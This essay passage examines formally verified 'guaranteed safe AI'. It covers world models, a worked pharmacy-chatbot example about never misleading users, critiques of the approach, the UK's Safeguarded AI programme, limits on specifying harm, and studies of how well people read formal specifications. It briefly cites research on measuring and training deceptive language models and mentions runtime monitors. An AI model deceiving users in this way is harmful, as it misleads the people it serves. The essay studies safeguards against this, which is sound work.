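- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or at least limits the probability that it doesn't.

A proof of safety could in principle refer to people's minds if the verifier has a world model. The verifier could then check the AI's effects, as in "never leave the user with a false belief about the date". Without a world model, it can check only the AI's inputs and outputs, as in "never send a message that contains a false date".

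Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is hard for chatbots. Whether advice harms someone can depend on many facts, and "harm" has borderline cases. A ban on advice that the AI itself believes is harmful would require a reliable way to extract the AI's beliefs. They say a rule against lying raises similar problems.

### What "the user is never misled" would require

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers questions about medicines and must never mislead anyone. Its specification first needs a definition of belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a behavioural definition by Ward and colleagues, in which someone believes a statement if she acts as though she had observed it to be true, and would act differently if she had observed it to be false. If a woman drives after taking a tablet, but would have stayed at home had she known it would make her drowsy, then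 by this definition she believes it won't. If she would act the same either way, her behaviour doesn't show what she believes. Researchers can test software against this definition by rerunning it with one input changed, but they can't rerun a person's decision under the same conditions.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures deception by the size of the gap between a listener's beliefs and the facts. Because the measure is based on beliefs and not the truth of each sentence, it can detect slightly misleading statements that add up over a long conversation.

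For the pharmacy, let $b$ be a user's estimate of her risk of drowsiness after she reads message $m$, and let $q$ be the true risk. Call her misled if her estimate is off by more than $d$. The world model then needs a set $B(m)$ of all the estimates that readers of $m$ might form. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in roughly this way, as a set of possible behaviours, and requiring the proof to hold for every one:

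$$m \text{ passes} \iff |b - q| \le d \;\text{ for every } b \in B(m).$$

Suppose that the true risk is 10% and $d$ is 10 percentage points. If readers of "drowsiness is common" form estimates between 5% and 60%, the verifier rejects that message. If readers of "1 in 10 people feel drowsy" stay between 5% and 15%, it accepts that one. (A fuller definition would also compare her estimates before and after, since the message hasn't misled a woman who already expected 90% and ignored it.)

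The result depends on $B(m)$. If the set includes every reaction that anyone could have, it includes people who misread "1 in 10" as "10 in 10", and the verifier will reject every message. If the analyst leaves those people out, the proof will be wrong about them. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

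$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If one message in 1,000 causes a reaction outside the set, the guarantee holds for all 1,000 messages with a probability of only $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. To raise that to 99%, the pharmacy would need an $\epsilon$ of about 1 in 100,000. By the usual rule of thumb, it would have to study about 300,000 readings without finding a failure. The proof does not reduce $\epsilon$, which here is a measurement gap.

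### Objections and a reply

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) criticizes the whole proposal in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, writing that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, likes formal verification but would rather researchers worked out directly what could go wrong and why.

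Another critic, Andrew Dickson, points to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, quotes this objection and Dickson's view that we should not expect "chatbots that come with proofs that they will never misinform".

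The co-author replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Biologists could show that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole human body. This test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Engineers can add a monitor that compares the running system with the model and switches to a backup if the two diverge. The co-author also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

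This answer works well where a cautious model still leaves the system useful and engineers can measure the relevant quantity. Neither is true of the pharmacy chatbot. A cautious model of its readers blocks every useful message, and a monitor would need another proxy to tell whether a reader had formed a false belief. The co-author concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain. It also works poorly for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless the differences between people average out. The co-author expects it to work better for systems that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids. The critics and the defender disagree about machines that make DNA, but they largely agree about proofs of what one user will believe.

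### What the research programme has pursued

Much of the practical work takes place in *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why it dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose. General AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

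Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0*, also makes cybersecurity the first target. The thesis discusses people mainly as those who write, check and are affected by specifications. Its open challenges include how to combine different people's views about acceptable risk, especially when information about their preferences is incomplete. ARIA has funded six teams to work on how specifications and verification can fit society's values. Their work could make decisions about what a specification requires fairer, but it would not provide a predicate for what one user believes at a given moment. The thesis lists dozens of possible applications, from compilers to hospital triage, and none involves proving what a user believes or has agreed to.

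The newsletter *Progress in GSAI*, now called *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), has also moved towards easier problems. Its author sees more value in uncontroversial work that nobody would otherwise do.

### Whether harm can be specified completely

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that harm cannot be completely specified. Amputating a limb may save a life, for example, and whether that counts as harm depends on context and on values outside any formal text.

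Young states the claim in information theory. Let $O$ be the truth about whether a case is harmful, and let $S$ be what the specification says about it. The *entropy* $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about $O$ before anyone consults the specification, measured in bits. The *mutual information* $I(O;S)$ is the amount of that uncertainty that the specification removes. The theorem is

$$I(O;S) < H(O),$$

so some uncertainty about harm always remains.

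In the proof sketch, Young argues that $O$ contains information the specification lacks because $O$ is external to it, but being external does not guarantee this. Suppose someone tosses a coin and writes the result in a notebook. The coin is outside the notebook and its result has an entropy of one bit, but the note leaves no uncertainty about the result. Information theory guarantees only that $I(O;S) \le H(O)$, with equality if the specification settles every case. To get the strict inequality, Young has to assume that some cases remain unsettled, which is what the theorem was meant to prove. A later summary in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) adds the condition that $H(O)$ is above zero, but the coin example meets that condition too.

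The conclusion is plausible anyway because people mean different things by "harm". If half of them count emotional distress and half don't, no text can match everyone's judgment of a cruel remark. Young calls this ambiguity *semantic entropy*, and in this example it is one bit.

Even so, an incomplete specification can be enough for safety, because it can forbid the cases it can't settle. Compare two rules for 1,000 equally likely actions, of which 100 are harmful:

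| | Cautious rule | Close-fitting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions forbidden | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless actions forbidden | 200 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 41% | 73% |

The cautious rule describes harm less accurately, since two thirds of what it forbids is harmless, but it blocks every harmful action. Young proposes the share in the last row, $I(O;S)/H(O)$, as a measure of alignment and says that a lower ratio means a more dangerous system. This measure wrongly ranks the cautious rule as the more dangerous of the two.

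Dalrymple and colleagues discuss cautious rules of this kind, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. Young proposes a similar remedy, hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. An engineer doesn't need to decide whether a cruel remark is harmful to establish that a very weak robot arm won't break anyone's bones.

But caution doesn't always help. In one of Young's examples, an AI has to choose between treating one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries. Either choice is the more harmful one on some reasonable understanding of harm, so neither is the cautious option. Inaction can also be dangerous. The care robot's original rule stopped it from calling for help when a person was unconscious, a fault that formal checking exposed.

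Cautious conditions for rules about states of mind tend to work by avoiding situations where the system would have to judge someone's state of mind. An assistant with no access to a man's medical history can't send it without his consent, however consent is defined. The pharmacy chatbot could pass every question about side effects to a pharmacist. A verifier can check such rules fully, but they remove much of what makes the systems useful. A rule that allows the assistant to send the medical history after certain clicks is cautious only if everyone who makes those clicks consents.

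### Leaving people out of the specification

Another response is to write a top-level specification that doesn't mention people. The idea comes from verifying whole computer systems. A program relies on a programming language, a compiler that translates it for the machine, and a chip. According to *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, by a researcher who builds formally verified systems, if engineers prove each layer separately, each proof depends on a long definition of the layer below. A mistake in that definition can invalidate the result.

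If engineers prove all the layers correct together, the definitions in the middle become steps in one large proof. A serious mistake in one of them makes the proof fail, and any mistake that remains can't affect the final guarantee, so an auditor needs to read only the specifications at the top and the bottom. One of the researcher's projects is an internet-controlled lightbulb with a single proof covering all its digital parts.

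In a 2026 essay, the same researcher applies this to AI. The essay compares humans to a complex old computer system, the worst kind of thing to have in a specification, because evolution did nothing to make human values understandable to code. A more complex specification tends to make the program and then the proof more complex, since the proof may have to consider how each pair of concerns interacts. Ten concerns make 45 pairs, and forty make 780. The essay suggests that an AI could still build detailed models of people, but only as intermediate steps towards a goal that doesn't mention people.

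The essay's analogy is memory safety, which roughly means that different parts of a program don't interfere with one another's data. Memory safety is hard to define exactly, but according to the essay, it matters because it lets programmers reason about one part at a time. If they can prove what each part does separately, they already have that benefit and don't need an exact definition.

Consent could partly work the same way. It matters largely because it gives people control over their money, data and bodies, and a developer can specify some of that control directly. For an agent that spends money, the rule might be "every payment waits 24 hours, the owner gets a notice immediately, and one click cancels it". This rule doesn't mention consent, and a verifier can check it against a model of the payment system. It also lets an owner who approved a payment without reading the request cancel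 it before the money is sent.

But the rule only helps owners who notice the message, so the developer would still have to study how many do. It also works only because the agent can hold a payment back without doing much harm.

Consent also matters for a different reason than memory safety does. If a program does everything its users want, few of them will care whether it meets a definition of memory safety, but a patient whose surgeon operates without permission has a serious complaint even if the operation goes well. Keiser, who defends both inner and outward consent, regards acting against someone's will as a wrong in itself. If a top-level specification mentioned only health, a successful operation would satisfy it even without the patient's permission. The essay acknowledges that people may not be clever enough to write a specification that leaves them out.

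### Whether people can read a specification

A specification can be precise but hard to understand, and people can validate it only if they can tell what it allows. Ammann expects this validation to become more important as AI produces more of the proofs, because trust will then depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people can do this. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they asked 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, to check plans for a team of robots playing capture the flag. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for conditions that must hold at certain times. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. Here is a made-up specification in a similar style:

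$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{distance to opponent} > 1) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}(\text{at the flag}).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "throughout the period" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some time in the period", so the robot must stay more than one square from its opponent for 20 steps and reach the flag at some point. Doing both doesn't guarantee a win, because the robot also has to bring the flag home.

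Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. Wrongly accepting a specification is the more dangerous mistake when checking a safety rule.

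Translating the formulas into English or showing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. All the participants were new to this task, so auditors might improve with practice. But Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than those for any real system.

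A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, in which people work through the material instead of only reading it. It reports an average accuracy of 65% and no significant difference from active learning, with or without feedback. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) states the conclusion of a larger experiment in its title. The experiment had 86 people judge whether logical statements matched what a piece of code does.

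*Viverra* (2026) reports the more encouraging result that people answered eight of ten questions about programs more accurately when the code came with verified statements about its behaviour. But each question was based on one of those statements, so some participants may have only looked up the answer, as patients could do if they had the consent form during a comprehension test.

Slow, expert reading does find mistakes. For *AuXSpec* (2026), an author with experience in the proof language Lean compared 300 formal reference problems with their English descriptions and found confirmed errors in 21, and a proof exposed an error in one more. The reviewer had to support every error with a test case, a much stricter procedure than reading a formula and deciding whether it seems right.

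Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of the behaviour that a specification allows. This could work well for rules about consent, because a nurse who can't read a formula can still judge a story. But the story has to describe the person as well as the recorded values. Almost anyone would approve "the user's assent is recorded as true, so the phone sends the file". A reviewer is much more likely to object to "the man taps 'yes' because his sister is sitting beside him, so the phone sends her his medical history".
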